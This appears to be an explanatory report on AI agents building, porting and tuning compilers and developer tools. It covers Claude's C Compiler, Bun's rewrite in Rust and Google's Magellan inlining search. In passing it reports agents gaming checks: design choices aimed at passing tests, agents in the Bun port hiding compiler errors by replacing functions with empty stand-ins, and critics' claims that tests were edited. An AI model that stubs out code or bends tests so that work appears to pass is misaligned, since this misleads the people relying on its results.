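# Can AI speed up compilers and developer tools, and would the gains feed back into AI itself?

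## What does a compiler do, and what would it mean to speed one up?

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a processor can run. Each instruction does something very simple, such as adding two numbers, comparing two numbers or jumping to another place in the program. Few people write these instructions by hand. Programmers instead write in languages such as C, Rust or Swift and let the compiler translate. The compiler is part of a toolchain, which also includes a linker, a build system, a package manager, a test runner and other tools.

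AI models now write and tune parts of these toolchains. AI companies also use them to build the software that trains and runs their models, so better tools might help produce better AI, which might improve the tools again. How far that could go depends first on what a compiler does and which part of its work gets faster.

### From source code to a tested program

The usual design for a compiler has three parts: a front end, an optimiser and a back end. Lattner, in *LLVM*, describes how this works in LLVM, the open-source framework behind clang (a compiler for C and C++) and behind the Rust and Swift compilers. The C function below, a close relative of one of Lattner's examples, adds two whole numbers in a roundabout way:

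```c
unsigned sum(unsigned x, unsigned y) {
    if (x == 0) return y;
    return sum(x - 1, y + 1);
}
```

Given 3 and 4, the function calls itself with 2 and 5, then with 1 and 6, then with 0 and 7, and returns 7.

Clang's front end first preprocesses the file, pulling in any text the file includes from other files. It then parses the result by splitting the text into symbols and arranging them in a tree. For `sum`, the tree has a branch for the test `x == 0` and a branch for each `return`. Clang also works out the type of every expression at this stage, so most warnings and error messages come from here, according to *clang*, LLVM's manual page for the compiler.

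Clang turns the tree into an intermediate representation, or IR, a simple language halfway between source code and machine code. In LLVM's IR, `sum` becomes a comparison with zero, a conditional jump, a subtraction, an addition, a call and two returns. The IR isn't tied to any particular programming language and is mostly independent of the processor. Lattner points out that a shared representation lets M front ends and N back ends support M languages on N kinds of processor, which would otherwise need M × N compilers.

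The optimiser then runs a series of passes over the IR. Each pass rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller without changing what it does. Some rewrites are trivial, such as replacing X − X with 0 for whole numbers. For `sum`, one pass can turn the self-call into a loop, since the function has nothing left to do once that call returns. Another can detect that the loop adds one to `y` exactly `x` times and replace the loop with `x + y`. If `x` is a million, one addition then replaces a million calls. In *You can't fool the optimiser*, Godbolt (2025) compiled four oddly written addition routines for an ARM processor, one of them recursive like `sum`, and each became a single `add` instruction.

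The back end turns the IR into machine code. It selects the processor's instructions, decides which values to keep in registers (the few storage slots inside the processor), and puts the instructions in order. The output is an object file, which covers only one piece of a program. The linker merges the object files into an executable and connects each call to `sum` elsewhere in the program to the place where `sum` ended up. In a large project, a build system runs these steps and recompiles only the files that a change affects. Finally, the test runner executes the program on cases with known answers, such as 3 + 4 = 7.

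### Why compilers rely on rules of thumb

Replacing `sum` with one addition is an improvement wherever it happens, but many optimisations help in some places and do harm in others. The standard example is function inlining, which replaces a call with a copy of the called function's body.

Godbolt's *Inlining* (2025) gives an example. A function `change_case` converts one character to upper or lower case, depending on a flag. A second function, `make_upper`, calls it for every character in a string, always with the flag set to upper. Once the compiler has copied `change_case` into `make_upper`, the flag is a known constant, so the compiler can delete the lower-case branch and reduce the loop to eight instructions. Most of the gain in such cases comes from this simplification rather than from avoiding the function call.

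The drawback is that every copy makes the program larger. A processor reads instructions from a small, fast memory called the instruction cache, and a larger program may not fit in it. The extra code also takes longer to compile.

So the compiler must decide whether to inline each call site, a place where one function calls another. A program with n call sites allows 2ⁿ combinations. At 100 call sites that is about 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion combinations a second would need some 40 trillion years. Cleverer search takes much less time, but Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Magellan* that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best answer for every large program in a practical time. Shyamsunder (2026), in *Formal Performance and Compile Time Guarantees for Compiler Optimization Heuristics*, compares it to the knapsack problem, which is to choose the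 most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. Here the items are call sites, each with an expected benefit and an amount of code that inlining would add. The knapsack problem is already hard, and the comparison understates the difficulty because inlining one call changes the added code and expected benefit for later ones.

Compilers therefore use heuristics, rules of thumb for whether and how to apply an optimisation. LLVM's inliner starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers. At each call site, it estimates how large the copied body would be after simplification and compares this estimate with a threshold (*MLGO*, 2021). If it inlines the call, it updates its estimates and adds any newly exposed calls to its list. Chen and colleagues count 2,115 lines of code in these hand-written rules. Such heuristics are a natural target for automated search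 because they contain many numbers that engineers chose by experience, and anyone can test a different choice by rebuilding the compiler and measuring the code it produces.

A heuristic can come with a guarantee, though so far only in a simplified model. Shyamsunder's model counts only the delay that arises when inlined code crowds the instruction cache. If x call sites share a cache line, each is delayed by ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers. The heuristic goes through the call sites and reverses any inlining choice when doing so lowers that site's own delay, until no reversal helps. With N call sites and E cache lines, and with a and b no larger than A and B, it stops after at most E(AN² + BN) reversals. The total delay is then at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. A compiler could also stop after a fixed number of steps, accepting a slower program to shorten compilation. Production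 compilers weigh many more factors and offer no such guarantee.

No one can build a perfect compiler, meaning one that always produces the smallest possible program. Such a compiler would have to reduce every program that runs forever without doing anything to a one-instruction loop. It could then be used to determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. A better compiler is therefore always possible, but the proof doesn't show whether the remaining gains are large enough to matter.

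### Three kinds of speed

People use "a faster compiler" for at least three things:

- Build time is how long the toolchain takes to turn source code into a runnable program. Developers and agents feel it whenever they change something and wait to try it.
- Generated-code speed is how fast the program runs once the compiler has produced it. Whoever runs the program gets the benefit.
- Kernel speed concerns AI chips. A kernel, in this sense, is a small program that runs one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two large matrices, on a GPU or similar chip. Strictly this is a case of generated-code speed, but engineers often obtain it by rewriting the kernel itself and leaving the compiler alone.

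Making the generated code faster tends to make the build slower. Clang users choose the balance with a setting. `-O0` does no optimisation and compiles fastest, while `-O3` adds optimisations that take longer or enlarge the code, to try to make the program faster. In LLVM 2.8, an old release, Lattner counted 67 passes at `-O3` and none at `-O0`. Release builds that must run fast normally use `-O3`, according to *MileStone* (2026), a paper on choosing the order of passes.

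*TPDE* (Schwarz, Kamm and Engelke, 2025) describes an extreme case, a back end that generates machine code in one pass over the program, where LLVM makes many. Starting from the same optimised IR on an Intel processor, it generated code about 86 times as fast as LLVM's back end at `-O1`, but the resulting programs took 1.54 times as long to run. To illustrate with invented times in those proportions, suppose LLVM takes 86 seconds to generate the code for a program that then runs in 10 seconds, while TPDE takes one second and the program runs in 15.4. Generating the code and running it once takes 16.4 seconds with TPDE and 96 with LLVM, but from the sixteenth run onwards LLVM's total is lower. An agent that tests each build once before editing the program again should therefore prefer TPDE, unlike a company that will run the same build for months.

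The same work also shows that speeding up one stage may do little for total compile time. On unoptimised code, TPDE was about 12 times as fast as LLVM's quickest back end on the Intel machine, but compilation from start to finish sped up by only 17% on average, because LLVM's back end had taken just 15% of the time.

Smaller trade-offs between compile time and program speed are more typical. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), extra inlining in CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, made programs about 1% faster and compilation 4 to 6% slower. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes a more ambitious optimiser that uses a logic solver to look for better code. It made the median compilation take 1.49 times as long in its fast mode and 3.49 times as long in its thorough mode, with a worst case of 44 times. The full slowdown would apply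 only to a project's first build, and afterwards only to the functions developers edit.

Compiler developers have mostly favoured the speed of the generated code over the speed of compilation. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) measured GCC from version 5 to version 14 and found that compilation got steadily slower, especially at `-O3`, while the compiled programs got faster. But the two goals don't always conflict. A better algorithm inside the compiler can shorten builds without making the output worse. Because a compiler is itself a compiled program, better generated code can also make the compiler run faster, through bootstrapping (compiling a compiler with an earlier version of itself).

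### The two toolchains of an AI company

An AI company needs the same general toolchain as any other software company. Clang compiles its C and C++ code, and rustc compiles its Rust code. Web applications and many command-line tools are built with JavaScript and TypeScript tools, such as type checkers, which look for errors, and bundlers, which pack many source files into a few. Build systems coordinate these tools. The toolchain can affect AI products directly. For example, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, Codex CLI, is written in Rust (*The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, 2026), so the speed of rustc affects how quickly OpenAI's engineers can rebuild it.

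The machine-learning toolchain turns a description of a model into kernels and arranges for the chips to run them. XLA, a compiler that Google developed, turns a model's network of mathematical operations into code for GPUs and for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Triton is a language, with its own compiler, for writing GPU kernels in a style close to Python. `torch.compile`, a feature of the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, records the operations that a model performs and merges some of them into larger kernels, so that intermediate results do not have to travel to the chip's main memory and back. On GPUs it commonly does this by generating Triton code.

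These compilers face choices as hard as inlining. Chen and colleagues studied one of them in XLA, which is how to divide a model among many chips. Each operation can be split in several ways. The split affects how much computation is needed, and neighbouring operations that split their data differently must exchange it over the network. The compiler has to keep total computation and communication low without exceeding the chips' memory. The two toolchains also share parts. XLA and Triton both use LLVM to produce GPU code, so some improvements to LLVM could benefit both.

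The machine-learning toolchain is used for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training runs a model on large amounts of data and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it to reduce its errors. Inference runs the finished model, which takes in text as a series of tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and produces new tokens.

### How an agent works, and where faster tools would help

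An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, editing files, running commands and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex. The software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can take hundreds of these rounds. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the same pattern in Claude, which reads the code, makes an edit, runs the tests and repeats if necessary.

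Making software faster involves a cycle of four steps: propose a change, build the program, test that it still works, and measure its speed. In Magellan, a system Chen and colleagues built at Google, an AI model proposes new inlining rules, the system rebuilds LLVM with them, and the rebuilt compiler then compiles a large benchmark program. The model uses the score to make its next proposal. In a search for faster programs, 100 rounds that each tried 40 settings took about a week, or roughly an hour and 40 minutes a round. Chen and colleagues say the resources needed to compile and evaluate each candidate limit the search.

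Faster tools could therefore help AI development by finishing builds and tests sooner, so that engineers and agents can try more ideas in a day. The saving applies only to the part of each round spent running the tools. The rest goes to the model's own inference, measurements that must run for a certain time to be reliable, and people reviewing the result.

The other route is to get more useful work from the same chips. A faster kernel lets a company train a model in less time, train a larger one in the same time, or answer more requests. Build time hardly matters here, because the company compiles a kernel once and may run it billions of times. Faster kernels also help agents, because they speed up the model's inference, which is the part of the agent's cycle that a faster compiler doesn't shorten.

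## Can AI agents build and rewrite compilers and developer tools?

In Magellan, the AI model edits only the inlining rules of a compiler that people wrote. Producing a whole compiler is a much larger job, because its stages depend on one another and a mistake in any of them can produce incorrect programs without warning. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic published an experiment in which agents wrote a whole compiler with very little human help. Three months later, agents rewrote Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that Anthropic owns and uses in its products.

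### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The result, Claude's C Compiler, is 100,000 lines long and can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini used.

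Carlini specified in advance that the compiler had to be compatible with GCC, support several back ends and use an intermediate representation suited to optimisation passes. He left the other design decisions to the agents, which had no internet access.

The harness, the software that runs the agents, is a short script that starts a new session whenever one ends. Claude gets the same prompt each time, with instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and choose the next piece. No agent manages the others. Each works in its own container, an isolated environment with a private copy of the code, and sends finished changes to a shared copy through Git, the standard tool for recording and combining changes to code.

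To avoid duplicated work, an agent locks a task before starting it by writing a small text file, with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, into a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git accepts only the first claim, and the second agent has to pick another task. When an agent finishes, it merges the other agents' changes with its own, uploads the result and removes the lock. Each session starts with no memory of the last one, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the project.

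Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Nobody was checking the code as the agents wrote it, so a faulty test would have led them to work on the wrong problem. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts that build open-source programs, and added tests when he saw new kinds of mistakes. He also adapted the tests to the model's weaknesses. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and will run tests for hours, so the harness offers a fast option that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always gets the same sample, so it can notice when a change breaks something, but the samples differ between agents so that together they cover all the tests.

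This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel is a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini used GCC as a reference. A new test harness compiled most of the Linux kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. Suppose, to take an invented number, that Claude's compiler handles 100 files. If the resulting kernel works, the bug is not in those files. If it fails, the harness can recompile 50 of them with GCC and test again, and after about seven rounds of halving only one suspect file is left. Each agent started from a different random selection, so the agents found different bugs and could again work in parallel. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs took a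 further search.

Even with all its optimisations switched on, the finished compiler generates less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off, even though Carlini had assigned one agent to improve the generated code. A company that rebuilt its software with this compiler would get slower programs.

It has other gaps. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes of code for that phase. Claude's compiler produces more than 60, so it passes this part to GCC. The agents' own assembler and linker still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Some projects did not compile at all. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do. The models had been improving quickly,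 though. Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler.

### Implementation and design

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and its full history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls the compiler real progress and a milestone for the industry, and compares it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. The agents set up the basic architecture in the first major commit (a recorded set of changes), and it follows the textbook plan of front end, optimiser and back end. The intermediate representation has instructions that LLVM developers would recognise by name.

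Lattner's explanation is that LLVM and GCC code was in Claude's training data, and that Claude in effect translated large parts of both into Rust. He doesn't criticize Claude for this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built clang. But "from scratch" can mislead, because the agents started with a good knowledge of how existing compilers work, even though they could not look anything up.

His main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests, whereas a person would have built something more general. He expects the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite, and says its reported bugs appear to confirm this.

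This leads Lattner to distinguish implementation from design. AI does well when success is easy to check, such as when the program compiles, passes its tests or runs faster. An agent can then keep trying until the result is right. Inventing a new way to structure a compiler is different, because no test exists for an idea nobody has had yet. Lattner found nothing novel in Claude's compiler, and he expects engineers to spend more of their time deciding what to build.

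The first half of the argument has good support, which is encouraging for anyone who wants faster tools, because build time and program speed are easy to measure. The second half has less support. Carlini asked for a conventional compiler that behaves like GCC, and he chose the form of the intermediate representation himself. Agents that follow such a request will produce a conventional design, whether or not they could have invented another.

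### A language the model has never seen

If Claude's compiler draws so heavily on LLVM and GCC, a natural next test is to have a model write a compiler for a language that has none. In Anthropic's "novel compiler" test, the model receives the specification of an unusual new programming language and a set of test cases, and has to write a working compiler without further guidance or examples.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which covers the company's tests of the model before release, reports scores of 93.7% on the basic test cases and 67.27% on the complex ones. Anthropic's threshold is 90% on the complex cases, which it estimates would take a person about 40 hours. Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the C compiler, did about as well.

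The same model that wrote a compiler able to build Linux failed roughly a third of the complex tests in an unfamiliar language. That fits Lattner's view that familiarity helped a great deal. But the comparison is loose, because Carlini's agents had two weeks, a working compiler to check against and a person who kept improving their tests.

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results on the complex cases for three later models. The table sets them beside Sonnet 4.6's score from its own card in February:

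| Model | Complex tests passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.3% |
| Anthropic's threshold | 90% |

The best model's failure rate fell from about 33% in February to about 15% in July. The compiler task is one of only two in Anthropic's set on which Opus 5 does not beat the human threshold. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, so the July figures may understate what its models can do now. Even a score above 90% would not resolve Lattner's worry, because Anthropic scores the compiler on the test cases it provides, and a compiler can pass those and still fail on other programs.

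### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Besides building experimental compilers, AI has been used to rewrite a tool that people depend on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used an early version of an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to move Bun's whole codebase to Rust from another programming language in May 2026. Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside the browser, and it includes a bundler, a package manager and a test runner. It gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun.

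His reason was memory bugs. A program that borrows a block of memory must give it back exactly once. If it uses the block after giving it back, it may crash, and if it never gives the block back, memory slowly fills up. In Zig, Bun's original language, programmers have to write clean-up code at each place that needs it. Rust does much of the clean-up automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that had caused bugs in Bun.

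Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner chose to translate them as literally as possible and leave improvements for later, so that the team would still recognise its own code. He spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide. Other agents went through every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448.

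For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers worked in separate sessions because, in Sumner's experience, a model tends to favor code it has written, much as a person would. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once and produced 1,300 lines a minute.

None of this code worked at first. The agents worked through roughly 16,000 errors from the Rust compiler, then got Bun's basic commands to run, then moved on to the tests. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, so it could check the Rust version just as it had checked the Zig one. On Linux alone it makes nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

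Sumner had to step in several times. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the code ran Git commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. Each time, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

The new code replaced the old in Bun's main codebase 11 days after the port began. At Anthropic's list prices, the port would have cost about $165,000. By July the Rust version had about 780,000 lines, which works out to roughly 21 cents a line, compared with 20 cents for Claude's C Compiler. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. That may be optimistic, since The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that a rewrite planned for nine months can end up taking more than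 two years. Sumner says the team would never have attempted it by hand, because that would have meant a year without fixes or new features.

By early July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig version. One bug leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time a program used Bun to bundle its files. After 2,000 bundles, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. The port had also introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and updated a list of files. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of release builds, so the feature worked for developers testing Bun but broke for users.

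Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Its typical start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, but according to Sumner, hardly anyone noticed any other change. This is a small working example of AI improving its own tools, since a Claude model rewrote the software that Claude Code runs on. The direct gain is tiny, because saving a twentieth of a second per start makes no difference to an agent that then works for an hour.

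### The critics and the release

Andrew Kelley (2026) responded in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* the day after Sumner's post. Kelley created Zig, and Bun used to give Zig's foundation $60,000 a year, but the two teams had fallen out well before the port. He admits that he hadn't thought the technology was ready and that Sumner succeeded. But he blames Bun's bugs on years of rushed work, and says Bun's team could have removed them from the Zig code by spending enough time on it.

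Kelley's best argument is about the tests. Sumner relied on the test suite to show that a million lines of new code were safe to merge, although no person had read them all. Kelley asks why anyone should trust a suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. He is right that passing the tests doesn't prove the code correct, as the 19 regressions show. But the suite was only one of the checks. The Rust compiler rules out many memory bugs, except in the 4% of the code that the team marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules. After the merge, the team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuously testing Bun's parsers with automatically generated input.

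Kelley also disputes that the change of language deserves credit for Bun's better performance. Sumner measured the new version as 2 to 5% faster and pointed to link-time optimisation, in which the compiler optimises across separately compiled parts of a program. Kelley replies that Zig had offered this all along. If so, Bun could have had much of the speedup without changing languages. Sumner also writes that Bun's team was already testing the Zig version with random input, but Kelley says the team told him it wasn't.

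Kelley also noticed that Sumner had given no build times. The Zig compiler, which is about as large as Bun was, builds on Kelley's machine in 16 seconds from scratch and in 90 milliseconds after a small edit. A much slower build would delay every later change to Bun. The Bun team evidently cares about build time, since it split the Rust code into about 100 separately compiled parts to reduce it and had earlier modified its own copy of the Zig compiler for the same purpose.

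Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May, mentions other critics who said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's post says that no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't rule out edits.

By late July, the complaint was that the rewrite seemed never to finish. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a stable release. Over 18 days, the number of unmerged changes from the project's AI account had grown from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood argued that the $165,000 left out the cost of running the tests and of all the work since the merge. If that work cost $10,000 a day, the total would be close to $800,000. The daily figure is a guess, but it is fair to point out that the 11 days covered the translation and that the work of preparing it for release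 came afterwards.

People outside the project found evidence that the new version worked. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported finding the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun in his copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's applications, had found that the old version's database connections could stop working after a server was paused and restarted. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who said that the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly.

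The stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. In *Bun 1.4*, Sumner and colleagues (2026) list more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features. They also report that Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, a much bigger gain than the port itself had brought, and attribute this to changes in how Bun manages memory. *Bun v1.4.1* followed on 4 September with 202 more fixes. The objection about the missing release therefore no longer applies, but the questions about build time and the full cost remain.

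### Which early limits have fallen

Size is no longer the obstacle it was in February, when Opus 4.6 struggled to extend a 100,000-line compiler without breaking it. In May, Fable 5 translated more than half a million lines of code from one language to another, and the result went into a product that runs on millions of computers. But Bun's agents had the advantage of a complete working program to copy and a large test suite to check their work against. Paul Dix, a programmer whom Willison (2026) quotes in *9 posts tagged “bun”*, thinks this objection understates the achievement. In his view, AI can produce and refine very complex software wherever people can build a good way to check it. People can often do this for compilers and developer tools because an existing tool can serve as the reference for its replacement, as GCC did for Carlini.

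Faster rewriting also changes which improvements are worth attempting. In the same collection, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto says that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. A team that knows its tool would run faster in another language no longer has to give up a year of other work to rewrite it.

Later models have built other demanding system software from an empty folder. Suiche (2026), in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, describes an operating system core written in Rust and modelled on the Windows kernel. It starts up in an emulator and passes all its self-tests. Fable 5's part took 38 minutes, but the whole project ran for a few weeks and involved more than one model.

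When Lockwood looked in July, Claude's C Compiler had received no changes for months, so the code it generated was still poor compared with GCC's. The Bun port doesn't show whether newer models could close this gap, because translating a tool faithfully requires none of the optimisation work that makes a compiler's output fast.

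## Can AI make compilers produce faster or smaller programs?

Claude's C Compiler produces slow programs because it lacks the decades of tuning behind GCC and LLVM. Most researchers who want AI to improve compiled programs therefore keep the mature compilers and use AI to improve particular decisions inside them.

### Early learned optimisers

Google began with inlining in 2021, when its MLGO project replaced LLVM's hand-written inlining rules with a small neural network trained to reduce program size. The network made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's strongest size setting did. Google uses MLGO in Chrome for phones, in Android apps and in its Fuchsia operating system, according to an October 2025 talk by Chen and colleagues.

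*Enhancing MLGO Inlining with IR2Vec Embeddings*, a later proposal on LLVM's forum, gives the network IR2Vec embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a piece of IR does. In early tests, these made programs up to 3.8% smaller than MLGO's inliner did without them. LLVM has adopted at least part of this work, since its *InlineAdvisor.cpp*, the file that selects an inlining method, now contains code to load IR2Vec data.

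AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, sped up sorting in a standard library that compiled C++ programs use. The library's sorting routines rely on smaller ones that sort three, four or five items, and AlphaDev learned by trial and error to write these one processor instruction at a time. Its routine for three items needed 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. LLVM's C++ library replaced its hand-written routines with AlphaDev's, which made sorting five items up to 70% faster but sorting more than 250,000 only about 1.7% faster. DeepMind's later system, AlphaEvolve, can work on much longer programs because it uses a language model to edit source code.

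Meta's LLM Compiler (2024) is a family of language models trained on 546 billion tokens of LLVM IR and assembly code. It predicts which compiler passes, in which order, would make a given program smallest. Engineers normally find a good order by trying many and measuring each one. LLM Compiler achieved 77% of the benefit of such a search without the repeated compiling. But it has to make a new prediction for every program, whereas Chen and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could add to the compiler once and use on every program.

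### How Magellan works

Magellan, which Google described in January 2026, combines AlphaEvolve with Vizier, an autotuner (a program that searches for good numerical settings). Google has also used AlphaEvolve on the kernels behind its AI models. For inlining, Magellan works as follows:

1. Engineers mark the part of LLVM's source code that the AI model may change. At the start, this part holds a rule that never inlines anything. The model, a version of Gemini, writes a new rule in C++. It leaves numbers such as size limits open, as settings that anyone can change when running the compiler.
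2. Magellan rebuilds LLVM, compiles a large benchmark program with it and measures that program's size or speed.
3. Vizier tries other values for the open numbers and measures again, while the rule itself stays the same.
4. The best score, the settings and the logs go back to AlphaEvolve, which picks promising rules from earlier rounds and has the model write variations on them.

The rule decides only whether inlining is worthwhile. LLVM checks separately whether inlining is allowed, so a bad rule can make a program slower or larger but not incorrect.

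When the model had to choose both the logic and the numbers, more than 65% of its candidates failed. Leaving the numbers to Vizier cut that share to 13%, because once a rule compiles, Vizier can try many settings without new code from the model or a rebuild of the compiler.

### Smaller programs

Chen and colleagues first tried to make programs smaller, because a program's size doesn't vary between measurements. They tested on one of Google's internal search applications and ran the experiment in two ways. In the first run, the model could combine only the 38 measurements that MLGO's network uses, such as how many places call a function. This run soon beat LLVM's rules but levelled off with a program 4.27% smaller than theirs. In the second, the model received only the call and had to work out what to look up in LLVM. This run started badly, but after a day and a half it made the program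 5.23% smaller than LLVM's rules did. A later run with Vizier, which the first two didn't use, passed 5% in about five hours.

The resulting rule has 143 lines, few enough to read, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's hand-written one. The comparison is a little unfair because LLVM's rule also has to account for speed, and Chen and colleagues say that an AI-written rule that covered as much might not be so short.

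The rule gives each instruction in the called function a weight. Calls, jumps and returns weigh 3, memory accesses and floating-point arithmetic mostly weigh 2, and nearly everything else weighs 1. Functions with fewer than 10 instructions always qualify for inlining. Functions of up to 150 instructions also qualify if the program uses them in only one place, since the compiler can then delete the original. Functions that never write to memory get a generous limit. For all other functions, the rule compares the total weight with a limit that starts at 25. The limit drops by 20 if the programmer or the build has marked the function for small size. It rises by 7 for each argument, and by another 10 if that argument is a constant.

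Suppose a short function marked for small size has two arguments, writes to memory and has a weight of 34. Its limit is 25 − 20 + 14 = 19, so the compiler does not inline the call. If both arguments are constants, the limit rises to 39 and the compiler inlines it. The higher limit makes sense because constant arguments can let the compiler delete some of the copied code, as in Godbolt's `make_upper` example, where a constant argument let it delete half.

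The rule adds the 7 points per argument when the argument's type matches the type that the function expects. But the LLVM query that the rule uses to find the called function returns nothing when the types don't match, so every ordinary argument earns the points and the rule's penalties for mismatches never apply. Chen and colleagues nonetheless count the type check among the rule's useful ideas. An evolved rule can score well and still contain code that does nothing, and its maintainers will have to work out what that code is for.

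The size reduction carried over well to other programs. The rule made versions of the search application from four successive months 5.75% to 5.95% smaller. Across more than ten production programs, it reduced size by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for MLGO's neural network. This shows that a rule people can read can do as well as a neural network they can't interpret. It doesn't show that evolved rules are better, because Google had trained the network about two years earlier and did not retrain it for the test. Since two very different methods came within 0.3 percentage points of each other, better inlining decisions may not be able to make programs much smaller.

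Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler strategies that cut software's storage footprint by nearly 9%. This probably refers to the Magellan work, since the figure is very close to Magellan's average. The review doesn't make clear whether Google now ships programs built with the new rule.

### Faster programs

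Speed is a harder target, because it varies from one run to the next and because Magellan has to run a large program to measure it. Chen and colleagues used clang as the benchmark, so any gain would also make later rounds of the search slightly faster. They compared the new rules with a clang build that was already well optimised through link-time optimisation and profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses a record of which parts of the program run most often.

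A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro started from a rule that never inlines and levelled off after 60 rounds, producing a clang 2.4% slower than the one built with LLVM's own rules. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, started from the same rule and had not beaten LLVM's rules after 100 rounds. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule from the older model's search, it finished 0.61% ahead of LLVM's rules.

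They conclude that the searches had stalled before reaching a real limit. That seems right, since a better rule existed. But they describe only one search of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference in results between starting from scratch and continuing.

The winning rule's settings suggest that more gains may be available. Vizier raised the rule's starting limit to 200 and multiplied it by 10 for calls that run often. Both numbers are the highest values the model had allowed, so a wider range might have produced a better rule. The rule also inlines very readily. A call counts as running often if it runs more than an eighth as many times as the function around it, which includes most calls outside rarely used branches. These calls get a limit of about 2,000, on a scale where most instructions count as 1. Another of the ten settings, a penalty for functions that call themselves,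 has no effect because the surrounding code rejects those calls before the rule runs.

The Magellan paper drew a sceptical reply on comp.compilers, a long-running discussion group for compiler developers. In *Re: Paper: Magellan* (2026), Derek argues that Google only used a language model to choose tuning parameters for a well-established optimisation, and complains that the paper gives results to two decimal places without error bars.

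The first complaint goes too far, because the model wrote the logic of the rules, starting from a rule that did nothing, and Vizier chose the numbers. The complaint about error bars is fair. In their October talk, Chen and colleagues reported a search on the same task that ended only 0.2% behind LLVM's rules, but in the paper the older model levelled off 2.4% behind. Differences between the two experiments may explain this, but the gap between their results is more than three times as large as the final gain. Each round also tried 40 settings on one program, and the best of several thousand attempts tends to look better than it is. The size rule did well on programs that the search had not used, but Chen and colleagues report a speedup only for clang.

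### Register allocation and AI compilers

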